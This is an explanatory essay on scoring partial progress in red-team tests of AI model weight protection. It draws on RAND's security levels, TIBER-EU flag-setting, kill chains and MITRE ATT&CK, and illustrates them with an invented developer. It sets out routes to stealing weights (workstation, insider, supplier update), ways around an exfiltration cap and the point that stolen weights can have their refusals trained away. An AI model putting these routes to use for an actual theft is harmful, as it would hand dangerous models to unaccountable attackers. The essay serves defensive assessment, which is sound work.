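# Scoring partial progress along an attack chain in red-team exercises

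## What a red-team test of model weight protection involves

In a red-team test, people attack an organisation, with its permission, as a real adversary would. The organisation learns how far such an adversary could get and whether its staff would notice. For a company that develops AI, the most valuable target may be the single file that holds its model weights.

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Producing them takes a lot of computing, data and engineering. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison; RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief with a readable copy of the weights also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers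 fit, but can perhaps infer it from the weights.

Once a model's weights are stolen, the developer cannot get them back, and nobody can disable the copies or check that all of them are gone. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time, referring to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the RAND report's lead author, who explains that developers cannot monitor how a stolen copy is used and that a thief can train away its refusals of certain requests. A stolen model also remains dangerous after a better one comes out. Nevo worries most that someone will use a stolen model to do something terrible, and last year's model may be capable enough for that.

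### Who takes part

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which describes how banks, payment systems and similar institutions should test their live systems, sets out the roles in detail. The red team plans and carries out the attack, using scenarios based on intelligence about the institution's likely attackers. The blue team consists of the defenders, including those who work for outside suppliers. Its members do not know that a test is running, which matters because the test is partly of them. Nevo remarks that it is no surprise when defenders catch an attack they know is coming.

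The control team is the small group of insiders who know about the test. It sets the scope, manages the risk, decides what help the red team gets, and can halt the exercise at any time. The ECB wants some of the team's members to be at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, because a defender who doesn't know about the test might otherwise call the police.

### Record, score and verdict

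The "result" of a test can mean its record, its score or its verdict, so two people who disagree about the result may be talking about different things. The record is an account of which systems the red team reached and when, what help it had, and what the blue team noticed. A score is a number or grade computed from the record by a rule. One example is the number of flags (agreed, checkable objectives) that the red team reached. A verdict is a yes-or-no judgment of whether protection held, based on a failure criterion fixed before the test.

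Two assessors can agree on everything that happened in the exercise and still disagree about whether the protection failed, because one counts access to the weights as failure and the other counts only their removal. A more detailed record will not settle this, because the assessors differ on what the protection was meant to prevent.

A test under the ECB's framework "will not result in a 'pass or fail'", and the aim is for the institution to learn. The institution can receive an attestation, a signed statement that the test followed the rules. The attestation doesn't depend on how well the defences did, so a bank can receive one even if the testers compromised every critical system. A bank can lose it by letting word of the test get out beforehand. This makes sense for an exercise in self-improvement, but it is less useful to a developer that has assured a government or the public that its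 weights are safe from a given kind of attacker, since the people it assured will want to know whether that is true.

### Why a test usually ends before a completed theft

The most obvious reason is time. In the SolarWinds operation, which according to Nevo is estimated to be the work of a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the attackers had undetected access to their victims' networks for about 14 months. A red team usually has weeks or months, and its client pays for all of that time.

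Law and ethics also rule out some attacks. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking model weights, including bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover. The ECB wants contracts with red teams to forbid blackmail, threats to employees, bribes and unauthorised destruction of equipment. These untested attacks are a significant part of the threat. Nevo gives the example of fifty employees with full read access to the weights, each of whom the chief executive trusts with 98 percent confidence not to steal them. If the fifty act independently, the chance that none of them steals is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. A red team cannot find out which employee would take a bribe and can only imitate the outcome, so RAND recommends that the developer give the team employee credentials and let it act as the disloyal insider.

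If a red team moved the real weights out, the copy on the testers' machines might be easier for a real thief to reach. The ECB lists disclosure of data among the inherent risks of any test on live systems, and disclosure of weights is permanent. RAND's stricter levels bar third parties from any access to the weights, so an outside team that completed its attack would break the policy it was testing. Test designers can avoid these problems by having the team target a harmless surrogate file instead, but the team then shows only that it could move the surrogate, and someone must judge whether it could also have moved the weights.

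### RAND's five security levels

The red team also needs an adversary to imitate. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each of which includes the capacities of those below it. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class that a system should withstand. The definitions are short, and their exact wording matters when judging whether a system meets a level.

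| Level | What the system does, in RAND's words | Operations in the matching class | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | OC1: hobbyists, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | No number given |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | OC2: professional individuals, and capable groups on untargeted or low-priority work | No number given |
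| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | OC3: leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Two |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | OC4: many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run over 100 times a year | Four |
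| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" | OC5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority | Eight |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency can fall in OC4 for a routine operation and in OC5 for one its government considers a high enough priority.

None of the definitions requires theft to be impossible. The words "likely" and "most" allow exceptions, so one successful attack by a team playing an OC4 adversary is evidence against a claim to SL4 but does not strictly refute it. At SL5, the claim itself need only be plausible. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt from 2026 to turn that level into requirements, uses the slightly firmer wording "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations", which omits "most" and "claimed". A developer that adopts SL5 should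 say which wording it means.

RAND also lists security measures for each level, but says these lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about those for higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Because experts disagree so much about which measures work, a completed checklist cannot show that a developer has reached one of the upper levels. This is a good part of the reason to have a skilled team try to steal the weights.

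RAND does not say whether, for its security levels, an attack succeeds when the attacker gains access or only when the weights leave. Since the report concerns the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, to "thwart" an attack most naturally means to stop the attacker from obtaining them. RAND uses a lower bar when it asks experts to estimate how feasible each method of attack is. There an attack succeeds if it "directly contributes to the attacker’s ability to steal model weights", even as one link in a longer attack chain, the sequence of stages from first contact to final objective (security specialists often call it a kill chain). Getting nearer to the weights therefore counts, but running code on a random company device with no useful permissions does not. RAND uses this definition to rate single methods of attack and does not propose it as a failure criterion for a whole developer.

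### What RAND asks of outside testers

RAND first calls for third-party testing at SL2, where an accredited outside organisation must review the system and run a penetration test, a search for technical weaknesses, before anyone considers it secure. At SL3, the outside team should be elite and well funded, with access to the system's design and code and any further access that lets it test more of the system. RAND wants special attention to the interface through which staff and software use the weights. By SL4, the testers need a proven record against capable foreign intelligence services. A team should also start at the server that stores the weights and look for ways out, so that the developer learns about the last part of an attack even if no attacker has yet completed the first part.

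From SL3 upward, a developer must maintain independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. Reviewers test every layer separately, and RAND treats the failure of one as a failure of the system's security, so a system can fail a test even if the weights were never within reach.

Nevo would bring in outsiders because a company's own employees cannot be the only people to declare it secure when that declaration affects what the company may do. Organisations have told him that their red teams always get in but are always detected. This is weak evidence of good detection if the team gains nothing by staying hidden, since it will not try very hard to hide. Nevo would therefore tie part of the team's pay to success. Because no client can match a state's budget, he would also make up some of the difference by giving the team privileges, such as credentials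 that a capable attacker would probably obtain anyway. A test that starts with such access already granted is called assumed breach.

### An invented developer

All later examples concern one invented developer. It keeps its weights in a single 1-terabyte file; RAND noted in 2024 that some leading models were already at least that large. The developer encrypts the file in storage, and a key service releases the decryption key only to the servers that run the model. Those servers send data to the outside world through a single link, which hardware limits to 50 gigabytes a year. That is 5 percent of the file, the proportion RAND offers as an example for SL4.

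The stored file is a terabyte of encrypted data that an attacker cannot read without the key. The weights are readable only in the memory of the servers that run the model. They are readable there because the developer has not adopted confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data even while a program uses it.

At the permitted rate, the whole file would take 20 years to pass through the link, but that figure overstates the protection. RAND points out that a thief could store each number in as little as four bits and still have a decent model, and that part of a model may be dangerous by itself. It therefore advises developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller. For the invented developer, this means 100 gigabytes, which would take two years to transfer. In a twelve-week test, about 11.5 gigabytes could leave, even if the red team had the link to itself.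 Unless the team defeats the cap or finds another way out, it cannot complete the theft during the test, however skilled it is.

Real cases are more complicated than this example. The invented developer has one weight file and knows where it is, whereas RAND accepts at SL2 that untracked copies may exist inside a developer's network. RAND's experts also disagreed about output caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

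Suppose a red team spends twelve weeks attacking this developer, starting from an ordinary employee's workstation. By the tenth week, it can run its own programs on one of the servers that run the model and read the weights in memory. The blue team hasn't noticed. The test ends two weeks later, and no part of the weights has left the developer's control. Did protection fail if the team got most of the way?

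## Dividing the attack into stages

To judge how far a red team got toward the weights, an assessor needs a description of the full attack chain, written before the test and divided into stages. Each stage is defined by what the attacker has gained by the end of it, such as control of an administrator's account. The method doesn't matter, and attempts that gain nothing don't complete a stage, however many the attacker makes.

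Security specialists have published several general attack chains, and a test designer will usually want to borrow from them. But most of their creators wanted to help defenders understand attacks, and even a chain that does this well can be poorly suited to assessment.

### Seven phases in a fixed order

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, introduced the best-known chain, which divides an intrusion into seven phases. The paper takes the name "kill chain" from American military doctrine, which breaks an attack into six steps, from finding a target to assessing the damage. It is called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process.

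| Phase | What the attacker does | What the attacker has gained at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Chooses and researches targets | Knowledge |
| 2. Weaponization | Packs malicious code into a file that looks harmless | A prepared file, still outside |
| 3. Delivery | Sends the file to the target, for example by email | A file inside the organisation |
| 4. Exploitation | Gets the code to run, through a flaw in the software or a person's mistake | Code that has run on one machine |
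| 5. Installation | Installs a hidden means of access | A lasting presence on that machine |
| 6. Command and control | Connects the machine to a server outside | Direct control of that machine |
| 7. Actions on objectives | Pursues the original aim, typically exfiltration | Anything from a route to a second machine to a completed theft |

The paper defines each phase by what the attacker does, as shown in the middle column. The last column redefines each phase by what the attacker gains, which is the form an assessor needs.

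Hutchins and colleagues claim that an attacker must get through every phase to reach the objective, so that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". A mitigation is a defence that stops the attacker rather than only raising an alarm. If the claim holds, an assessor can measure how far an attack got by the last phase completed, without checking the earlier ones. Hutchins and colleagues reason the same way when they let analysts who detect an intruder at one phase assume that the previous phases succeeded.

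To show why phases matter, they describe three attempts by the same attacker over seven months, all of which the defenders stop. In December, the defenders block the attack at delivery, but they find that the file exploits a flaw they have no defence against. In March, the attacker uses the same exploit in new packaging and sends it from new infrastructure. This gets past the defences that worked in December, and the attack is stopped only later in the chain. By June, the defenders have used what they learned to put mitigations in place from weaponization through to command and control. A list of outcomes would show three equal successes, whereas a record of how far each attempt got shows that the March attack came closer to succeeding than the December one.

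That series is an illustration, but the paper also reports a real case from March 2009, in which Lockheed Martin's defenders faced three malicious emails in three weeks. The third exploited a flaw that neither the defenders nor the software's maker knew about. The attack still failed because the attacker had reused parts of the earlier attempts, which the defenders recognised at the delivery stage.

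The third email got no further than the second, but it carried an exploit that no software update could have stopped at the time. The depth an attack reaches is good evidence about the defence that stopped it, but poor evidence about the defences behind that one. A result of "stopped at phase 3" means that phases 4 to 7 went untested. Hutchins and colleagues therefore ask analysts to work out how a blocked attack would have continued.

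### Goals without an order

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real attackers behave. Its two main kinds of entry are tactics and techniques. A tactic is a short-term goal, such as gaining initial access to a network, and a technique is a way to achieve it, such as phishing, which uses deceptive messages (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). The first public version, released in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. According to MITRE's October 2026 *Updates*, version 20 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques for attacks on ordinary organisations' systems. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have separate catalogues.

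MITRE displays the tactics as columns, running from reconnaissance on the left through initial access and lateral movement (spreading from machine to machine) to exfiltration and impact on the right. Because this looks like a sequence, a scorer might treat the columns as stages and count how many the red team got through.

According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics have no order, and a single intrusion may not involve all of them, because an attacker's goals change during an operation. Some tactics, such as persistence (keeping access) and stealth, recur on almost every machine the attacker reaches. A red team could therefore log techniques under ten tactics without leaving its first workstation, while a quicker team with entries under five is already reading the weights. The number of tactics measures how varied the team's behaviour was, not how far it got. Strom and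 colleagues also warn against using the catalogue as a checklist, and think it unrealistic to expect any organisation to cover every technique.

ATT&CK is more useful for labelling what happened at each stage. Portland State University's *Adversary Models*, a 2026 course page, recommends using a kill chain for the sequence of an intrusion and ATT&CK for the individual actions. The record of a red-team test then shows which stage the team reached, with ATT&CK labels for the actions it took to get there.

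*Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, Pols's 2017 master's thesis at Leiden University, merges and extends Lockheed Martin's phases and MITRE's tactics into the Unified Kill Chain, an ordered arrangement of 18 phases. It includes phases inside the network, where Lockheed Martin's chain has almost none, and it puts ATT&CK's goals in an order. This makes it the best of the three as a source of candidate stages for a theft that begins at an employee's desk and ends in a data centre. However, the 18 phases are ones that may occur in an attack, and an attacker can succeed without some of them, so reaching phase 14 doesn't mean that the attacker has completed 14 phases and has four left.

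### What a single line leaves out

The most common complaint about the 2011 chain is where its phases fall. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, wrote that the chain reinforces an old-fashioned focus on the network's perimeter and on keeping malicious software out. The criticism has some merit, since six of the seven phases lead up to control of one machine and the seventh covers everything the attacker does after that. Hutchins and colleagues also call it essential to move detection and mitigation to earlier phases.

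That advice is sensible for a defender who receives malicious emails every week, but it is of little use in scoring the twelve-week test at the invented developer. The red team there began with an employee's workstation, which an attacker reaches at the end of phase 6, so it was in phase 7 from the first day. By the tenth week it could read the weights in a server's memory but was still in phase 7, so the 2011 chain would record no progress. Malone's 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency*, dealt with this problem by adding stages inside the network.

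The chain fits insider attacks even less well. Malone quotes Patrick Reidy, who spoke about insider threats at the FBI and thought the model was excellent for external attacks but not quite right for insiders. A disloyal engineer doesn't need to deliver a file or install a backdoor, because the employer has already provided an account and access to the office. ATT&CK doesn't fill this gap either, because according to Strom and colleagues it focuses on how external adversaries break into networks and operate inside them.

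Even external attackers don't always go through every stage once and in order. An attacker with a stolen password can log in without weaponizing or installing anything. Someone who uses one compromised machine to reach others may repeat exploitation, installation and control several times. Attackers can also lose access, for instance when the blue team resets an account, and then have to return to an earlier stage to regain it.

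Supporters of the chain have answers to most of these criticisms. Hutchins and colleagues allow for repetition, since in their last phase the attacker may use the first machine to reach others. They also cite two studies from 2009 that adapted phase models to insiders, so the approach can cover insiders if the phases change. Cloppert had addressed the charge of linearity before the 2011 paper, in *Security Intelligence*, a blog post for the security training institute SANS. He wrote that some phases may run in parallel and that the early ones can change places. In his view, the important things are how far the attacker has progressed, how much damage that implies and what the defenders must now investigate. The CyberWire's *Current state of MITRE ATT&CK* credits the 2011 paper with a similar insight, that all attackers have to complete some set of tasks to reach their goal, whatever their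 motives.

These replies are persuasive, but they defend a weaker claim than the original one. A thief who wants usable weights must at some point obtain them in readable form, and a copy must end up somewhere the thief controls, but no theft of weights requires an email attachment. For each stage on a proposed chain, the designer can ask whether a thief could finish without it. If so, the stage belongs to one route among several, and a defence placed there does not stop thieves who take another route.

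### Three routes to the same weights

A graph, a set of points joined by arrows, can represent several routes at once. Each point is something the attacker has gained, and each arrow is the step from one gain to the next. Researchers drew attacks as graphs before Lockheed Martin published its chain. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling* describes earlier work by McQueen and colleagues, who arranged five stages, from reconnaissance to damage, as a graph. They looked for the weakest links by estimating how long each compromise would take.

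For the invented developer, three routes are enough to show what is left out when the attack is drawn as a single line. In the first, an outside attacker starts from an employee's workstation. In the second, the attacker is an insider, an engineer whose job includes access to the restricted network that holds the servers running the model. The third goes through a supplier whose monitoring software the developer installs on those servers. Each row in the table is a point on the graph, and the numbers give its position on each route. The arrows run from each number to the next one in the same column.

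| What the attacker has gained | Workstation route | Insider route | Supplier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold on an employee's workstation | 1 | | |
| Lasting control of that workstation | 2 | | |
| An administrator's account | 3 | | |
| Foothold in the supplier's network | | | 1 |
| Control over the supplier's software updates | | | 2 |
| An altered update that the developer has accepted | | | 3 |
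| Access to the restricted network | 4 | 1 | |
| Own program running on a server that runs the model | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Weights read from that server's memory | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| A readable copy outside the developer's control | 7 | 4 | 6 |

"The red team reached stage 4" now has three meanings. On the workstation route, the team has entered the restricted network but has no program on any of its servers. On the supplier route, the team's program is running beside the model. On the insider route, the team has already stolen the model's weights. If the developer ran one test on each route and reported that all three teams reached stage 4, readers would think the results were equal, even though only the insider team had stolen the weights.

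Fractions don't help much either, because the same access can give different scores on different routes. The team that could read the weights in week ten had completed six of seven stages, or 86 percent, counting the workstation it was given. An insider with the same access would have completed three of four, or 75 percent. The assessor should therefore state what the team gained ("weights read from a server's memory") and which route it took. The assessor may add a number to this description but should never report the number alone.

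The graph also shows that the claim about a single mitigation needs correcting. A defence stops the theft only if it lies on every route the attacker could take. Perfect protection of employees' workstations closes only one of the three routes. All three meet where the attacker's own program runs on one of the model's servers, so defences from that point on protect against every attacker on the graph. The separate routes also limit what a developer can conclude from a test. If a red team starts at a workstation and never obtains an administrator's account, the developer has learned something about that route up to that point, but nothing about what a disloyal engineer could do.

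The engineer has the shortest route, starting at the restricted network with only three arrows left. SL4 requires four independent layers, so a developer that claims SL4 against its own engineers must have at least two layers on one of those arrows.

A red team can also skip stages. If the workstation it takes over belongs to the engineer, the team may move directly from the first point on its route to the fourth. It would then score two if the assessor counts completed stages, but four if the assessor goes by its position. Position is the better measure because it describes what the team can now do, and it is consistent with Cloppert's view that progress matters more than sequence. Because a team can also lose access it has gained, the record should give both the furthest point it reached and the point it still held at the end.

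This graph is still incomplete. An attacker might copy the encrypted file from storage and obtain the decryption key separately, in either order. Neither is any use alone, so the graph would need two branches that join at a step requiring both. These branches are worth including partly because an encrypted copy outside the company ordinarily counts as exfiltration, even if the thief can't read it yet. That is why the last row of the table specifies a readable copy. The branches also matter because the key is so small that the cap on the servers' link wouldn't stop it from getting out. If the encrypted file can leave storage over another connection, the thief would need only as long as that transfer takes, instead of two years.

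No designer will think of every route, and those left off the diagram tend to be overlooked. *Cybersecurity in practice*, a study of the daily work of security organisations, treats the kill chain as something that shapes what defenders regard as dangerous. A score sheet is likely to influence a developer in the same way, leading it to spend its money on the stages where it loses points. It would be sensible for the control team to ask the red team before the test which routes it would add.

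### How fine to make the stages

Designers divide attack chains to suit their purposes. Carnegie Endowment (2023) lists separate chains for account takeovers, online fraud and influence operations, many of them inspired by Lockheed Martin's 2011 chain. An earlier post by Cloppert, one of that chain's inventors, has six stages and combines exploitation and installation in a single "compromise" stage, though he says he and his colleagues sometimes separated them. The post counts movement between machines as command and control, so an attacker who has just reached a second machine is in the fifth of six stages. In the 2011 paper, the same attacker can be in the last of seven phases.

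The same attack by the red team that completed six of seven stages can receive different scores depending on which stage the designer subdivides. If the designer splits the third stage, gaining an administrator's account, into gaining a colleague's account, administrative rights on one system, and administrative rights across the network, the team has completed eight of nine stages, or 89 percent, because it passed all three. If the designer instead splits the last stage into removing a first fragment of the weights, a dangerous part, and a usable whole, the team has completed six of nine, or 67 percent, because it removed none of the weights. A developer that wants a reassuring score can therefore divide the end of the chain more finely than the beginning, and a red team that wants an impressive score can do the reverse.

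The same thing happens by accident when someone revises a shared scheme. The spring edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that ATT&CK's defence evasion tactic was split into two, stealth and defence impairment, in April 2026. A red team that hid its activity and switched off a monitoring tool would have scored one tactic in March and two in May. Anyone who compares results across years has to name the version of the scheme or rescore the old records.

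No single number of stages is correct, but some divisions are easier to justify than others. A boundary between two stages is useful where a team must get past a separate defence to move from one to the next, because the team can get stuck there. By that standard, the hypothetical developer could merge two of its stages, running a program on a server with sufficient rights and reading the weights in the server's memory. Little may stop a team that has done the first from doing the second unless the developer adopts confidential computing, which would put a real barrier between them.

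A boundary that no defence guards can also be worth keeping if the verdict might depend on it. The table separates running a program on the server from reading the weights because, if the record merged them, nobody could later apply a failure criterion that distinguishes between them.

Each stage must also end in a result that someone who was not there can verify, such as "access to the restricted network" rather than "good understanding of the network". The chain should have no more stages than the number of attempts can support. A developer that commissions one or two tests a year and divides the attack into 18 stages will see most of them once or never, so it will have very little data for estimating a conditional success rate for any of them.

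Finally, a count treats all stages as equal steps, and they rarely are. The red team took ten weeks to get from the workstation to the server's memory, but the one remaining stage would take two years at the permitted rate. It is better to keep the stages few and record how long the team spent in each than to split the last stage into ten-week pieces. Those pieces would only measure expected time, and they would be out of date as soon as the team found a faster way out.

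## Setting flags as intermediate objectives

People can disagree about whether a red team has reached a stage such as "access to the restricted network". The team might have logged in once and lost the connection a minute later, or found a password that should work but never tried it. The designer therefore turns each important stage into a flag before the test by writing down a concrete result and the evidence that will prove it.

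### From hidden strings to agreed objectives

The term "flag" comes from capture-the-flag contests, which took their name from the outdoor game. Organisers hide short strings of text, called flags, in programs or computers they have deliberately made vulnerable, and teams submit the strings they find. The first widely known contest took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 1996. *The Fun and Future of CTF* describes a contest that Davis, Leek and colleagues ran for university students around Boston, at a time when a tracking website listed 76 such events.

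A random string hidden in only one place works well as proof, because a team that submits it has almost certainly reached that place, and a computer can check the answer at once. But the string has no value outside the contest. In a test on a company's live systems, the flag is something a real attacker would want, and someone has to work out how the red team can prove that it obtained the flag.

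*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for compulsory tests at large financial firms and follows TIBER-EU closely, describes flags as key objectives in the systems behind a firm's critical or important functions. An attack path is the route testers follow to reach the flags, so the flags are set before testers look for a route. The practice predates the regulation. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Template* (2020) already had a chapter on setting flags.

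The definition does not say whether a flag can be an intermediate objective. The Dutch central bank's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026), a form for firms to fill in, equates flags with a firm's "crown jewels", which suggests that every flag is a final objective. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) uses the term more loosely. It refers to a team that cannot get to "the next phase or flag" in time, and it schedules milestones alongside the flags. The looser usage is better for a test of weight protection, because the red team often cannot reach the final objective in the time available, and a test with only that flag would usually end with nothing to report.

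### A flag's course through a TIBER-EU test

The control team sets the flags during scoping, before the red team starts work. It lists the firm's critical or important functions, then the systems that support each function, then at least one flag for every system in scope. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) requires each flag to include the aspect of security at stake and "what has to happen for the flag to be considered to be reached". The aspect is confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it correct) or availability (keeping the system running).

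The ECB gives two examples from payments between banks. In the first, the red team must demonstrate the ability to disrupt the network that carries payment messages and so delay transactions. In the second, which targets the gateway through which a bank sends those messages, the team must demonstrate the theft of funds by changing the receiving accounts. Assessors can see a changed account directly, but if the team stopped short of an outage, they have to judge whether it could have caused one. The flag "demonstrate the ability to exfiltrate the weights" also relies on judgment, which is a weakness because one assessor will accept a program on the right server with an open connection, while another will want to see a file arrive.

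The firm's management body should approve the scoping document, and the authority that oversees the test validates it, so the flags don't depend only on the people whose defences are under test. An AI developer would benefit from doing the same, because a head of security who sets the flags alone has a reason to make them hard to reach.

An outside provider then studies who might attack the firm and how. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), the provider and the firm revalidate the flags at the end of this work, because different attackers want different things. In the ECB's examples, criminal groups seek money through fraudulent transfers, while a state group wants confidential information. The ECB also pairs a flag, "Exfiltration of sensitive data", with a tactic and technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. A state that steals model weights to run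 the model needs a complete, readable copy, but an extortionist may need only a fragment to prove the threat is real. A test that imitates an extortionist should therefore have a flag for stealing a fragment.

Next, the red team writes a test plan in which each flag belongs to a scenario with a particular attacker, motive and target system. The plan must include at least three scenarios, independent of each other, and a timeline for at least twelve weeks of active testing, split into "in, through and out" phases. The ECB describes "in" as entry to the firm's systems, "through" as movement inside them and the final actions on the objective, and "out" as the testers' withdrawal. Exfiltration of weights therefore belongs to the "through" phase, despite the name "out", and a plan that schedules it for "out" will probably allow too little time for it. If the team misses a deadline, the control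 team can give it a leg-up, which is access or information that lets it continue.

The ECB describes finalising flags as a "fluid process" that may continue during active testing. This is reasonable when the aim is to learn, since a firm may retire a system halfway through and the red team would gain nothing by pursuing a flag on it. Changing flags is risky when the test has to end in a verdict, because a control team that sees the red team getting close to a flag could redefine it. A developer that wants a verdict should freeze the flags and their proofs when active testing starts. If it must change a flag later, it should record the date, the reason and how far the red team had got by then.

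The red team delivers its report within four weeks of the end of testing. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the report lists the flags reached and not reached, the attack paths that worked and those that failed, and any leg-ups. It must include evidence, such as screenshots and timestamped log files. The team also explains what it could have done with more time and how skilled an attacker would have needed to be. The ECB gives the example of a test that imitates a state attacker when a moderately skilled hacker with existing tools would have succeeded. Similarly, if a team playing an OC4 adversary reaches the model weights with methods that an OC2 attacker could use, the result counts against a claim to SL2 as well as one to SL4.

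If the red team does not reach a flag, the record should say why. A defence may have stopped the team, time may have run out, or the team may never have tried because it found a better route. Only the first is evidence that the defence works. The blue team's later report shows which of the red team's actions it detected.

### Techniques or outcomes

Security specialists disagree about what a flag should be. SpecterOps, a company that sells red-team tests, objects to flags that name an attacker's technique. In *How to Set Red Team Objectives that Produce Value* (2026), it uses "Obtain domain administrator credentials" as its standard example of a weak objective. A domain administrator controls all the accounts and computers in a typical office network, so the credentials are an obvious target. SpecterOps would rather the team test whether an attacker with access to a company workstation could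 reach confidential customer data.

The argument is that administrator access is only one way to reach the data, and often an unnecessary one, so obtaining it does not show what was at risk. If the client insists on a particular method, the team may also overlook other routes that matter just as much. At the invented developer, a team that takes over the engineer's workstation can reach the data without an administrator's account, as a thief could. If told to obtain one first, the team might spend several weeks on an unnecessary step.

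SpecterOps also wants an objective to be specific, answerable within the limits of the test, relevant to a real risk, and connected to a decision. To check the last of these, it suggests that clients ask what they would do if the red team succeeded. If they probably wouldn't change anything, the objective isn't worth pursuing. The same question is useful for intermediate flags. A developer may well already assume that some workstation will be compromised and do little when one is, but if a team reads the decrypted weights, the developer has to reconsider how it runs its models.

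SpecterOps supports this advice only with a few anecdotes from its own work, without figures. In one, people at the client came away with different ideas of what the test was meant to prove. SpecterOps is also less strict than its example suggests, because its list of valuable targets includes "tier-zero administrative control", meaning control over the systems that govern all the others. Domain administrator credentials are a common way to have that control. SpecterOps objects to making the credentials the goal of the whole test without asking what they lead to.

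Technique-based flags are easy to check and compare. An account either has administrator rights or doesn't, and one log entry can show which. Many companies have a domain administrator, so a developer can compare this year's result with last year's or with another company's. A flag such as "Reach confidential customer data" is harder to judge because someone has to decide whether one customer's record is enough, and the answer will differ between companies.

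The disadvantages of outcome-based flags are smaller when the target is model weights. Every AI developer has weights, and "the team could read the decrypted weights" means much the same at all of them. Checking this takes more work than looking up an account's rights, but it is possible. Outcomes are therefore the best choice for the main flags, with techniques recorded beside them as ATT&CK labels. A developer that wants to track administrator access from year to year can note when the team gains it without making it an objective.

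Guidance also differs on the number of flags. Under TIBER-EU, the red team tries to reach all of them, whereas SpecterOps builds each test around one primary objective and turns to others only once that one is resolved. In its experience, a team with two or three main objectives has to choose between them during the test, when the client should have chosen beforehand. A weight-protection test can have one primary objective, exfiltrating a readable copy of the weights, and use the other flags to mark progress towards it. The team should know that it may skip any of these other flags. Otherwise it may go back for one it no longer needs, particularly if each flag earns points.

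### Tests of a good flag

A flag should be observable, meaning that it names an event that either has or has not happened by a given time. For example, "a login that the research cluster accepted" is observable, but "broad access to research systems" is not.

A flag also needs evidence that someone who was not there can check. Screenshots are easy to make and misread, so it is better to have a second source that the red team doesn't control, such as the target system's log. The control team can also place a random string, like the ones contest organisers use, where only a successful attacker could read it.

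Ordinary events should not be able to trigger a flag. For example, a nightly backup to a rented data centre would satisfy the flag "surrogate file received outside the company" without any attack. Similarly, an email filter that opens an attachment to inspect it may run the red team's program, but the team has then reached only the filter, not an employee's workstation. Adding a sentence to the flag that states who must control the result usually prevents such false triggers.

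Finally, a flag should mean the same thing on every route. An administrator's account is progress for a team that starts from a workstation, but an insider, such as an engineer with access to the weights, has no use for one. If the score sheet has a flag for that account, the insider appears to have failed at an unnecessary step. Few early flags fully meet this requirement, so the assessor needs a way to record that a flag was not on the team's route.

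### Six flags for the invented developer

The invented developer's staff call everything in the restricted network the "research cluster", both the storage that holds the encrypted weight file and the servers that run the model. The surrogate file has the same format as the weights but contains random numbers, so it is useless to a thief.

| Flag | What the red team has gained | Proof |
|---|---|---|
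| F1 | Foothold on an employee's workstation | The team names the machine and its user, and the control team finds the team's program running there |
| F2 | Valid access to the research cluster | The cluster's log shows the login, and the team submits a random string that only users of the cluster can read |
| F3 | Encrypted weights readable as a file | The team submits fingerprints of 20 randomly chosen portions of the stored file |
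| F4 | Decrypted weights readable | The team submits fingerprints of 20 randomly chosen portions of the decrypted weights |
| F5 | Surrogate file staged for transfer | The fingerprint of the whole surrogate matches, and a short message from the same place reaches the team outside |
| F6 | Surrogate received outside | An observer from the control team checks the fingerprint of a readable copy on the receiving machine and notes its size and time of arrival |

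A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct a large piece of data from its code. The red team can therefore prove that it can read the weights without taking any of them away. When the team claims F4, the control team picks 20 positions at random and asks for the fingerprint of about a megabyte of weights at each. The red team calculates the fingerprints inside the cluster and submits only those. The two teams have to agree beforehand on how to order the weights, because software may rearrange them when it loads a model.

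The positions are random so that a team with access to only a small part of the weights is very unlikely to pass. A team that can read a fraction *f* of the weights has a probability of *f*²⁰ of answering all 20 correctly. That is about one in a million for a team that can read half the weights. It rises to about 12 percent for a team that can read 90 percent of them, but that team already has nearly all the access F4 is meant to detect.

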